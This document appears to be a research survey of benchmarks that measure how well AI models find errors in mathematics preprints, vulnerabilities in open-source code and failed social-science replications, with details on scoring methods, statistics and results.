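Errors are harder to distinguish from typos in mathematics than in other fields, because one wrong symbol can make a theorem false. The K2 Team calls a correction a typo only if a reader with the expected background could infer it uniquely from the text, without repairing an argument or weakening a claim. If a proof plainly uses "less than or equal to" throughout but one line has "less than", the reader can infer the correction, so it is a typo. If the theorem is true with one sign and false with the other, and the proof does not settle which one the author meant, the wrong sign is an issue.

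Each issue has one of three grades of severity, which depend on how much repair it needs:

- **Minor:** a short, routine fix in one place resolves the issue and its consequences, and no substantive claim gets weaker.
- **Moderate:** the repair takes more than that, such as a self-contained but nontrivial argument or a limited weakening of a claim. The repaired claims are still recognisably comparable to the original ones.
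- **Serious:** a full repair would need an essentially new proof structure or a major mathematical loss, or there is no supported repair at all.

The grade depends on how easily the affected result can be repaired, not on whether it is a main theorem. A wrong constant in a main theorem may be only a minor issue, while an error in an obscure lemma is serious if nobody can repair it. Severity therefore depends on the current state of mathematics. If someone found a short repair for the lemma next year, the issue would become minor even though the paper had not changed.

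Only 47 of the 717 issues are serious. This is unsurprising because these papers' authors later posted better versions, and authors who cannot fix a paper are more likely to withdraw it.

| Kind of issue | Example | Known issues | Average recall of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | A lemma claims a stronger form of convergence than the results cited in its proof can deliver | 210 | 53% |
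| Missing or violated premise | A proof applies an operator to an input for which the operator may not be defined | 173 | 44% |
| Theorem that overstates its proof | A theorem claims an error of order h⁴, but expanding the formula gives h³ | 93 | 55% |
| Overclaim in the text | The text promises faster-than-linear convergence, but the analysis proves only a linear rate | 131 | 35% |
| Faulty algorithm | A simulation allows negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative | 75 | 36% |
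| Other false assertion | A paper treats a formula that holds only in the limit as exact at a finite value | 35 | 32% |

The faulty algorithm shows what a critic has to do. The preprint simulates protrusions, whose amplitudes must never fall below zero. It models them as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard description of a quantity that random shocks push around while a steady pull draws it back towards an average. With an average of zero, the process X follows the equation

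dX = −θX dt + σ dW,

where θ is the strength of the pull, σ is the size of the shocks, and dW is a random shock that is equally likely to go up or down. If X starts at zero, its value at a later time t is a weighted sum of all the shocks so far. It therefore follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

σ²(1 − e^(−2θt)) / 2θ.

A normal distribution with mean 0 is symmetric about 0, so the simulated amplitude is negative with probability one half. This holds at every positive time and for every choice of θ and σ, so running the simulation in finer steps would not make negative values less likely.

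The simulation would be wrong even if a programmer implemented this process perfectly, because the mistake lies in the choice of process. To catch it, a critic has to connect the meaning of the amplitudes with a textbook property of the equation. Its severity depends on the rest of the paper. It would be minor if the authors could take the absolute value of X and change nothing else, but more serious if they had derived other results from the normal distribution, because they would have to redo those too.

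### What the models found in the 200 preprints

The K2 Team ran eleven models once on each paper and used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge which known issues each report matched. The table shows results for five of the eleven models. A perfect review finds every known issue in the paper and correctly identifies its severity and type, as well as the lemma or theorem if the issue is in a formal result.

| Model | Known issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every known issue found | Papers reviewed perfectly |
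|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 555 of the 717 issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. The six open-weight models together found 526. However, GPT-6 Astra reviewed only 24 of the 200 papers perfectly.

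The 12% figure makes GPT-6 Astra look worse than it is. A model fails on a paper if it finds every issue but grades one as moderate instead of minor, and two human referees would probably disagree about some of those grades too. The 46% figure, the share of papers in which GPT-6 Astra found every known issue, is more informative for an author who mainly wants to know what needs fixing. It still means that the model missed at least one known issue in more than half of the papers.

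All eleven models missed the same 72 issues, of which 57 were minor, 14 moderate and one serious. The serious one was a claim in the prose. The models seem to be generally weak at checking prose, since all of them missed the same 21 of the 131 overclaims in the text, a higher share than for any other kind of issue. One possible reason is that an overclaim involves no faulty calculation. The theorem and its proof may both be correct, and the critic still has to notice that a sentence in the introduction claims more than the theorem establishes.

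GPT-6 Astra's lead needs some discounting, mainly because it reports about 15 issues per paper, while the other models report between 2 and 7, and the scoring does not penalise extra flags. A model that reported two issues per paper, each matching a different known issue, would find 400 of the 717 issues (56%) and make no mistakes, but it would still score far below GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra raised about 3,000 flags to find its 555 issues, and the benchmark does not measure how many of the remaining flags are real issues.

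The comparison with GLM-5.3 suggests that the longer lists do matter. The two models found similar numbers of serious issues, 45 and 42. Of the remaining 670 issues, GPT-6 Astra found 76% and GLM-5.3 about 49%. This gap would be expected if GPT-6 Astra kept listing small problems after GLM-5.3 had stopped, but GPT-6 Astra may also be better at noticing them. Limiting every model to the same number of flags, as Zhang and Abernethy did for withdrawn papers, would help separate the two explanations.

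GPT-6 Astra ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at a medium one. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Claude Opus 5.5 also ran at its maximum and scored almost 24 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI makes the judge model as well as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the judge may favour those two. The K2 Team has not measured whether it does.

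### MathArena's search for counterexamples

Building a test set from revisions means waiting for authors to find their own mistakes. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, searched for mistakes directly, as team member Tim Gehrunger describes in the Proofs and Prompts post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and rated for severity.

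A counterexample is unusually strong confirmation because a single one refutes a theorem, whether or not the author agrees. But the search can detect only false statements. It misses true theorems with broken proofs, and broken proof steps are the most common kind of issue in MathErrataBench. The search also covers only main theorems, so it misses errors in supporting lemmas, algorithms and prose.

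| Result for the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.5% |

In nearly two thirds of the earlier papers, at least one main theorem was false as literally written. For many of these papers, the problem was an edge case, such as an unstated condition that any specialist would take for granted. MathErrataBench's rule about typos would probably exclude many of them. The major errors, which are the ones to worry about, affected about one paper in seventeen.

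The later papers look much cleaner. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found, as many colleagues report doing. But over a quarter of arXiv papers from that period acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger allows that models may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments. If so, the later papers still contain errors that GPT-6.1 Sol missed. The search can't distinguish between these explanations. The estimated fall in major errors is also imprecise, because it rests on two papers where the earlier rate would have predicted about eight. The increase in the share of papers with no counterexample rests on far more cases and is unlikely to be due to chance.

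Castillo-Ramirez tried something similar on a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five turned out to be real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 article on algebra, which ends with a subtle calculation that its author had doubted for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of certain maps. This success rate is far better than one would expect from the benchmarks, but the sample is tiny, and nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

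If authors are checking their drafts with AI, the errors it catches before a paper goes online will never appear in a first version. Test sets built from revisions will then increasingly consist of errors that models missed, so recall on newer papers could fall even if the critics were getting better.

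## Test sets from software vulnerabilities disclosed after release

A tester can often confirm a software flaw without the developer's agreement, just as a counterexample refutes a theorem even if the theorem's author disagrees. If someone claims that a program lets one user delete another user's work, a tester can run the program and see. Test sets built from software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) therefore depend much less on anyone admitting a mistake than test sets built from papers do.

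### From private report to public record

Many vulnerabilities become known when an outsider reports them privately to the software's maintainers. Some organisations pay for such reports through bug bounty programmes, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in *BountyBench*. A report has a title, details of the weakness and steps to reproduce it. The steps are often unclear or incomplete, so the organisation's security staff may correspond with the reporter for weeks or months before accepting the claim. Most programmes keep the report confidential until the maintainers fix the software or a set period ends.

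By the time a flaw is disclosed, it usually has a CVE identifier that anyone can look up. *Revelio* (2026) gives an example from OpenEXR, a widely used library for image files. An AI system, also called Revelio, found that the library read one or two bytes from a table entry without checking that the entry was long enough to contain them. The maintainers confirmed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-42216, and fixed every affected release.

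The most useful part of a vulnerability record for a test builder is the link to the fix. Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository, and each recorded change is called a commit. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, publishes security advisories that often link to the commit that fixed the flaw.

Loose, Bienhüls and Hempel (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, note that security advisories appear a median of 25 days after the fix and that many fixes never get one. A test set built from advisories therefore leaves out the flaws that maintainers repaired without announcing them.

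### Restoring the code as it stood before the fix

Because a repository keeps its history, a tester can give the critic the version from just before the repair. Finding the right commit is harder. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) automated that step for flaws discovered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that make them fail.

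Each of these flaws comes with a saved input that triggers it. To find the fix, the team took the versions from the day before OSS-Fuzz declared the flaw fixed and tried the input on the middle one. If the fault still appeared, they searched the later half, and otherwise the earlier half, repeating this until only the fixing commit remained. The critic gets the version just before that commit. The team then rebuilt the versions before and after the fix and checked that the input triggered the fault only in the earlier one.

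About half of the candidates failed the first step because the programmer's note on the fix was uninformative or covered unrelated changes. Another 15% or so failed the second step, for instance because the input did not behave as expected. After further checks, the set now has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

A vulnerability disclosed after release is better confirmed than almost any error in a paper, because the maintainers changed their code to fix it and anyone can check that the fix works. The errors in SPOT, by contrast, are confirmed only by their authors' admissions.

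The same comparison can grade a critic. One flaw in BountyBench comes from Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete a project belonging to another organisation because the code never checked who owned it. The critic must submit a small program that demonstrates a flaw, and the grader runs it on the vulnerable version and then on repaired ones. If the program works on the vulnerable version but fails once the ownership check is added, the critic has found that flaw, and no judge model has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

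Reproducing a flaw works best when it has a visible effect. For memory errors in C and C++, testers can use a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program to report these errors as it runs. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, so Zhang and colleagues had to write a separate demonstration for each flaw. Adding a system or task took up to tens of hours.

A fault may also be reproducible but unimportant for security. Revelio's developers reported 16 of its findings as ordinary bugs because maintainers rarely regard that type of crash as a serious security problem. Somebody still has to judge how much such a fault matters, as with errata to papers.

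The record also shows when a flaw was fixed much more reliably than when it was introduced. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced 100 CVEs back to the commits that introduced them, using human experts and an AI workflow. Two leading automatic methods had F1 scores of only 33% to 40% on the same task. (F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only if a method finds everything and adds nothing false.) The fixes averaged about 39 lines and the commits that introduced the flaws about 253, so the mistake was usually part of a much larger change. A detection test needs only the version before the fix, but measuring how long a flaw went undiscovered requires identifying the commit that introduced it.

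### HoF-Bench

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, built a test from 95 CVEs that the security company AISLE had discovered with its own AI analyser. The test therefore contains only flaws that an AI had already found. It is named after the company's online Hall of Fame, which lists its discoveries. All of the authors worked for AISLE or were affiliated with it.

The flaws come from eight repositories. Four are written in C and provide basic infrastructure for the internet, including OpenSSL and curl. The other four are in PHP or JavaScript and include the medical records system OpenEMR. For each repository, the team chose one commit that contained all of its selected flaws, rather than restoring a separate version for each flaw. This makes the test easier to run, since a tester needs only eight downloads, but it excluded flaws that would have required a different version.

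For each CVE, the critic receives one to seven files, with a median total of 911 lines. It does not see the CVE identifier, the description or the fix. In half of the runs, a model first writes a short briefing, which Simecek and colleagues call generated context, on what the component does and where outsiders can send it data. The critic raises up to five flags, and a model reviews each one three times before deciding whether to keep it.

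The surviving flags go to a judge model, GPT-5.6 terra, which is given the CVE but not the name of the critic that raised the flag. It gives credit only if the flag identifies the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE. A flag that identifies only the right file and general type of flaw gets no credit. This is far stricter than ArxivMathGradingBench, where an objection to the right lemma counts even if the reason is wrong.

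Ten small, cheap models acted as critics, each running four times on every CVE with the briefing and four times without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. GPT-5.6 luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 (68%) over four runs, both with and without the briefing. Mistral Small 4 found the fewest, at most 38 in either condition.

None of the ten models was among the strongest available, so the 68% result is weak evidence about the limit of what AI can find. The figure is also less certain than the CVEs behind it, because nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand and OpenAI makes both the judge and the winning critic. But HoF-Bench's detailed answer key leaves less room for disagreement than the short withdrawal comments that divided WithdrarXiv-Check's judges.

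The briefings made little difference to how many known flaws the critics found. Across all ten models, critics found 514 of a possible 950 with briefings and 493 without, a gap that chance could explain. Critics with briefings raised more flags, about 4.1 distinct ones for every known flaw found, compared with 3.4 without. The test does not measure precision, because nobody checked whether the flags that matched no known flaw were real.

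The programming language made a large difference. The table gives the results over four runs with the briefing.

| Language | Known flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The gap persists within a single type of flaw, so it doesn't arise only because C programs have more memory errors and web applications have more faulty permission checks. Among the 37 flaws that involve permissions or logins, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, 5.8 each PHP flaw and 3.0 each C flaw.

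Simecek and colleagues speculate that the files of a web application usually show where untrusted data comes in, while a flaw in C may depend on conditions that build up over many function calls elsewhere. Larger files were also harder, even within C. But the four C projects also differ from the others in how heavily they have been inspected. OpenSSL and curl have had years of expert review and automated testing, which probably removed most of the easy flaws before AISLE's analyser was run on them. With only eight repositories, each mainly in one language, the test can't separate the effect of C from the effect of heavy inspection.

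### Repeated runs and different models

Each model found between 12 and 20 more flaws over four identical runs than in a single run. When a model found a flaw in at least one of the four runs, it missed that flaw in at least one other run 62% of the time. A test that runs each critic once will therefore understate what it can find, and may rank two similar critics in the wrong order by chance.

Repetition has limits, though. GPT-5.6 luna found 65 flaws in four runs, so a single run must have found roughly half of the 95. If every flaw had the same 50% chance of discovery in each run, independently of the others, four runs would find

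1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16,

or about 89 of the 95. The actual total was 24 lower. Some flaws are nearly certain to turn up and others have almost no chance with a given model, however often it runs.

A different model may find flaws that further runs of the first would never find. One run from each of the four best models would find 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four runs of GPT-5.6 luna. The gain is small, but it occurs even though the other three models are weaker than GPT-5.6 luna. Variety has a larger advantage when cost is compared. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the four runs of GPT-5.6 luna cost $128, though neither figure includes the work of checking the flags. All ten models together found 85 of the 95 flaws in their 80 runs per flaw.

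### How much the hints give away

HoF-Bench names the files to examine, which removes a large part of a security reviewer's job. The median repository in CyberGym-E2E has 1,811 files, and a reviewer has to decide which ones deserve attention before looking for flaws in them. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) treat this search for the relevant code, which they call localisation, as a separate skill in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*.

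Older tests did not test localisation, because they gave a model one isolated function and asked whether it was vulnerable. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, note that two well-known collections of this type, Devign (2019) and Big-Vul (2020), contain many wrong labels and duplicates. Wrong labels arise easily if a test builder marks every function changed by a fix as vulnerable, because programmers often tidy up unrelated code in the same commit. Duplicates inflate scores when a model trains on one copy and is tested on the other.

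PrimeVul, from 2024, improved the labels and removed exact duplicates, but it still presented functions without the surrounding code. A function that doesn't check its input may be safe if every caller does. A correct "yes" is also weak evidence that the critic found the flaw, since it may have objected to something harmless. *DREA* (2026) therefore introduces 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python code in full repositories, and uses a judge model to check whether the critic's reasoning matches the documented flaw. Loose and colleagues found another reason to rely on public records. When experts audited older data on security fixes, the wrong labels were concentrated in commits with no associated CVE.

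Newer tests supply the whole repository but differ in what else they reveal.

| Test | What the critic learns about the flaw | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoF-Bench | Which one to seven files to examine | A judge model recognises the same flaw | 68% of 95 flaws, four runs |
| *Revelio*, 100 known flaws | Which file contains it | An input that triggers the fault | 69% |
| VulnGym, hard cases | The advisory's title and description | Two key places in the code, each within five lines | 22.6% of 31 advisories |
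| VLoc Bench | The general class of weakness | The files that the fix changed | F1 of 23% over 500 flaws |
| BountyBench | Nothing | A demonstration that fails after the repair | 12.5% of 40 flaws, three attempts |

VLoc Bench is the test that Priyanshu and colleagues built.

Scores fall as the hints get weaker, but the tests differ in so many other ways that the drop can't be attributed to the hints alone. BountyBench's result comes from OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025. VulnGym's hard cases are those in which the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation has at least nine steps. Ji and colleagues tried seven models on them, none from the leading American companies. The best score amounts to 7 of 31 advisories. The same model found only 3 when it ran in different agent software, the program that lets a model search files and issue commands.

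VLoc Bench limits the critic to 15 commands per repository, which is very few for searching unfamiliar code. Its answer key is also somewhat crude, because the median fix changed three files and some of them may have needed changes without containing the flaw. Even so, for 38.4% of the flaws, none of the 27 models named a single correct file.

Priyanshu and colleagues also gave the models the repaired versions, where the right answer was to report nothing. GPT-5.5, which was best at locating the flaws, still named files in 72% of the repaired versions. Some of these flags may point to other flaws of the same general class, since a repository with one flaw fixed may still contain others. GPT-5 Nano named files in only 13%, but it was also nearly useless at finding the flaws, so a low rate of flags on repaired code can simply mean that a model reports very little.

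*Antaeus* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because the same model looked for the same 35 CVEs with and without a list of the functions most likely to matter. Claude Opus 4.7 found 5 of them in at least one of three runs when it explored each repository freely, and 13 when it worked from the list. Automatic filters and a model had produced the list without drawing on the known CVEs, cutting the functions to about a thirtieth while keeping every vulnerable one. Part of the gain may come from reporting more candidate flaws, since false alarms rose from 410 to 1,060 per run across all the repositories. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 gained much less from the list, going from 7 to 9.

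Telling an agent the general class of weakness also seems to help a little. In BountyBench, the flaws that at least one of eight agents found without hints had earned their original discoverers $5,825 in bounties. When the agents were told the class, the total rose to $8,830. These sums depend on a few discoveries, and two agents' individual totals fell.

Naming the file that contains the flaw probably raised recall for the general coding agents in *Revelio*'s test, such as Claude Code, which choose where to look and might never have opened that file otherwise. They found between 31% and 53% of the known flaws with the file named. *Revelio* argues that naming the file does not affect recall at all, because a critic will find the flaw in that file if and only if a scan of the whole project would have found it. That is plausible for the Revelio system, which goes through a project file by file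 and would eventually reach the right one. But the paper later concedes that the test does not show how the system would perform on an entire codebase.

A critic can also score low because it refuses the task, and a tester can't tell from a refusal whether it could have found the flaw. Companies train their models to refuse some security work because the same skills help attackers. In BountyBench, the o3 agent with the best detection score refused 14.1% of the time. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that caution partly explains why GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

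### CWE-bench and new flaws in real code

Critics may be better at finding flaws without hints than the results from BountyBench and VLoc Bench suggest. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on a task that looks harder. An agent receives a repository and a description of what the system does and which threats it faces. It is not told the type of flaw, its location or the number of places affected, and it has to repair the flaw as well as find it. A repair passes only if it blocks the prepared attacks and keeps the program working normally. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each of the 250 tasks four times, and 67.1% of its attempts passed.

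CWE-bench, however, injects new vulnerabilities into real repositories that had a real CVE. Its 150 private tasks therefore have no published fix, whereas training data may include information about public CVEs. But models missed real bugs more often than planted ones in RTLReviewBench, so a critic that finds two thirds of the flaws in CWE-bench may well find a smaller share of those that programmers introduce by accident.

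Better models must also account for much of the gap between 67.1% and BountyBench's 12.5%, because the two tests are about a year and a half apart and models improved rapidly in that time. The description of likely threats may help too, since the agent can learn from it what an attacker would want. Running the same agents on both sets would show how much of the gap is due to planting.

However, 67.1% is a cautious estimate of detection in one respect, because agents must also repair the flaw. An agent fails if it finds the flaw but fixes only three of the four places where it occurs, or if its fix breaks something else. Detection and repair rates can differ widely. In BountyBench, the o3 agent detected 12.5% of the flaws but repaired 90% of the flaws when given a description.

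CWE-bench also shows that agents with similar scores can differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 64.2% of the tasks per attempt and 72.8% in at least one of its four attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% in at least one of four. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It solved 138 tasks in all four attempts, more than any other agent, and had mixed results on only 44, so it had less to gain from repetition. Someone who can run only one scan might reasonably value that consistency.

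The three leading agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, alone. But the three agents had twelve attempts between them, and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four. With eight more attempts, it would probably have solved some of the 28 extra tasks, so these results are not clear evidence that variety helped more here than in HoF-Bench.

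## Failed replications as later evidence against a claim

Social scientists have repeated hundreds of published studies, and about half of the original results held up. A failed replication comes after publication and counts against the original claim, so it could be used in an answer key, but it is much weaker evidence of a flaw than a retraction or a CVE. Most tests that use failed replications have an AI system forecast whether a study will replicate rather than raise objections to it.

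### New data or the same data

In a reproduction, researchers rerun the original analysis on the original data, while in a replication they ask the same question with new data, such as data from new participants. The terms are easy to confuse because economists, for example, call a paper's published data and code its "replication package", although rerunning that code on that data is a reproduction.

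A failed reproduction often leads to a definite error. If a paper's own code gives a different number from the one in its table, either the code or the table is wrong, and somebody can find out which. AI systems can already search for such mismatches in bulk. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a language model on 4,452 packages from five economics journals, and the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Many are presumably small, but each points to a particular calculation. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' analyses with the original findings of 180 studies and proposed the method as a screening tool.

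A failed replication doesn't identify a specific error, as an erratum does, and the replication itself may be wrong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026) lists three ways this can happen: chance may hide a real effect, the new sample or setting may differ in ways that matter, or the replicators may make mistakes. It gives the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus the original claim was about, and the original team and the replicators may disagree about that.

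Such disagreements can be hard to settle. Archaeologists dated a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago, making it much older than any other known human site in the Americas. In March 2026, an independent team dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago (The New York Times, 2026). The original authors dispute the new date. SPOT's rule that authors must acknowledge the error would exclude this case, and nobody can yet say with confidence which paper should be in the answer key.

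A flawed study can still replicate. If the original study used a misleading measure or failed to rule out another cause, a faithful replication will probably have the same defect and get the same result. A critic that correctly pointed out the defect would then get no credit, because the claim replicated.

### How likely a failed claim is to be false

Suppose a project replicates 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true, and its replications detect a true effect 85% of the time. When there is no effect, 5% of studies still cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Half of those results point in the opposite direction to the original and don't count as successes, so a false claim passes 2.5% of the time.

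| | Replication succeeds | Replication fails |
|---|---|---|
| 600 true claims | 510 | 90 |
| 400 false claims | 10 | 390 |

Of the 480 claims that fail, 390 are false. As a formula,

P(false | failure) = (0.4 × 0.975) / (0.4 × 0.975 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.39 / 0.48 ≈ 81%.

So nearly one in five failed replications involves a true claim. A successful replication is much more informative, since 510 of the 520 claims that pass (98%) are true. The errors also limit how well any critic can score. A critic that classified all 1,000 claims correctly would still disagree with the replications on 100 of them, so its measured accuracy would be 90%.

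The 81% depends heavily on how often replications detect true effects. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) consider a less favourable case, in which the replication is no larger than the original study and the original result was only just significant, with a p-value of 0.05 (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect). They estimate that the true effect behind such a finding in experimental economics has a 16% chance of being close to zero. A failed replication raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

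For social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*, the same calculation starts at 76% and rises to 82% after a failure. The economics finding is still probably real after its failed replication and the social science finding is probably not, but nearly all of that difference existed before either replication. A failure changes the probability so little because replications of this size usually fail anyway, about 75% of the time in economics and 90% in social science. Vu and Faridani explain that a just-significant estimate often combines a small real effect with a lucky sample, and a new sample is unlikely to be as lucky.

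### What SCORE found

The largest recent source of replication results is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded from 2019 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It aimed to find a quick way to judge how far to trust a published claim. SCORE published its main results in April 2026. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, coordinated the replications and summarised the results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

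SCORE's 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018. They completed replications for only 164 papers, partly because many studies were too expensive or impractical to repeat. The usual standard for a successful replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the 274 individual claims replicated.

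About 40% of the papers showed no significant effect in the replication, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. If every claim had been false, chance would have produced about four significant reversals among the 164 papers, but there were 16. Most of these reversals probably reflect a real effect in the new data that contradicts the original claim, although a change of time or place could have reversed the effect. A significant reversal is therefore stronger evidence against a claim than a nonsignificant result, but both get the same label in a yes-or-no answer key.

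The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Pooling the original and new data gave the highest rate, but this method favours success because the original result was positive. Measures that require the two effects to be similar in size gave some of the lowest rates. A test builder could therefore get very different answer keys from the same replications.

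The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the original paper reported. But the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study with 545 participants, the median sample size of the replications, would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. This figure is pessimistic for true claims, because the median of 0.10 also reflects false claims with no effect, but the detection rate for true claims could still be well below 99.6%.

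The table repeats the earlier calculation with different assumptions. All three rows fit a replication rate of about half.

| Claims that are true | True effects detected | Replications that succeed | Failed claims that are false | Best possible accuracy for a critic that knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 53% | 94% | 96% |
| 60% | 85% | 52% | 81% | 90% |
| 75% | 65% | 49% | 48% | 73% |

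In the last row, a failed replication is no better than a coin toss at identifying false claims. The success rate alone can't show which row is closest to reality, but there is some evidence against the most optimistic one. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each original SCORE result with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. It rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, so a fair number of the "failures" may reflect real effects that the original study exaggerated. The paper also concludes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict.

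### How well people and machines predicted the results

SCORE also asked people to predict which claims would replicate. One team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets. Participants in these markets trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. The other team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates.

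*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly across several ways of calculating the forecast, and repliCATS 68%. The programme's press release gives the best results, 76% and 78%. With only 37 replications, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the data don't show which method is better.

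Another measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both groups of people had a median of 0.76, which is clearly better than guessing, and the highest score they could have reached may have been below 1. If the last row of the table were right, someone who knew whether each claim was true, but not how large each effect was, would also have scored about 73% on accuracy.

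The programme's three machine systems, MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets (a prediction market made up of trading bots), did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. They had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about each claim, partly because there were few replication results for the systems to learn from. So the failure is weaker evidence about what a machine could do if it learned from replications directly. Brian Nosek, the Center's executive director, told The New York Times that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be a lot more accurate to be used on its own.

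### The Brier score

To test newer systems, the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams give each claim a probability of replicating, and the Center grades them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of claims, fᵢ is the forecast for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim replicates but 0.81 if it fails, so false confidence is penalized heavily. A team that answers 0.5 to everything scores exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. Forecasts picked at random between 0 and 1 score about 0.33 on average.

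The score splits into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Calibration error** measures how far the forecasts are from the observed rates. If 70% of the claims given a 0.7 chance replicate, those forecasts are well calibrated.
- **Resolution** measures how well the forecasts separate claims with different prospects. A team that gives every claim the same probability has a resolution of zero, even if that probability is right on average.
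- **Uncertainty** depends only on the share of claims that replicate, r, and equals r(1 − r). It is highest, at 0.25, when exactly half of them do.

Suppose a team gives ten claims a 0.9 chance of replicating, of which seven replicate, and ten others a 0.3 chance, of which three replicate. Half of the 20 claims replicate, so uncertainty is 0.25. The team's forecast is 0.2 too high for the first group and exactly right for the second, so the average squared calibration error is (0.2² + 0²)/2 = 0.02. Each group's replication rate is 0.2 away from the overall rate, so resolution is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23. The team can tell which claims are more likely to replicate fairly well, but its overconfidence cancels half of the resulting improvement in its score.

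### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

According to the first-round report, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects for training. For each claim in the test, they received details of the article, the text of the result that replicators had chosen, and its effect size and p-value when available. They could use any automated approach, including language models and other machine learning methods. The test outcomes were not yet public, so nobody could look them up. Each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts, and only its best set counted.

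| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
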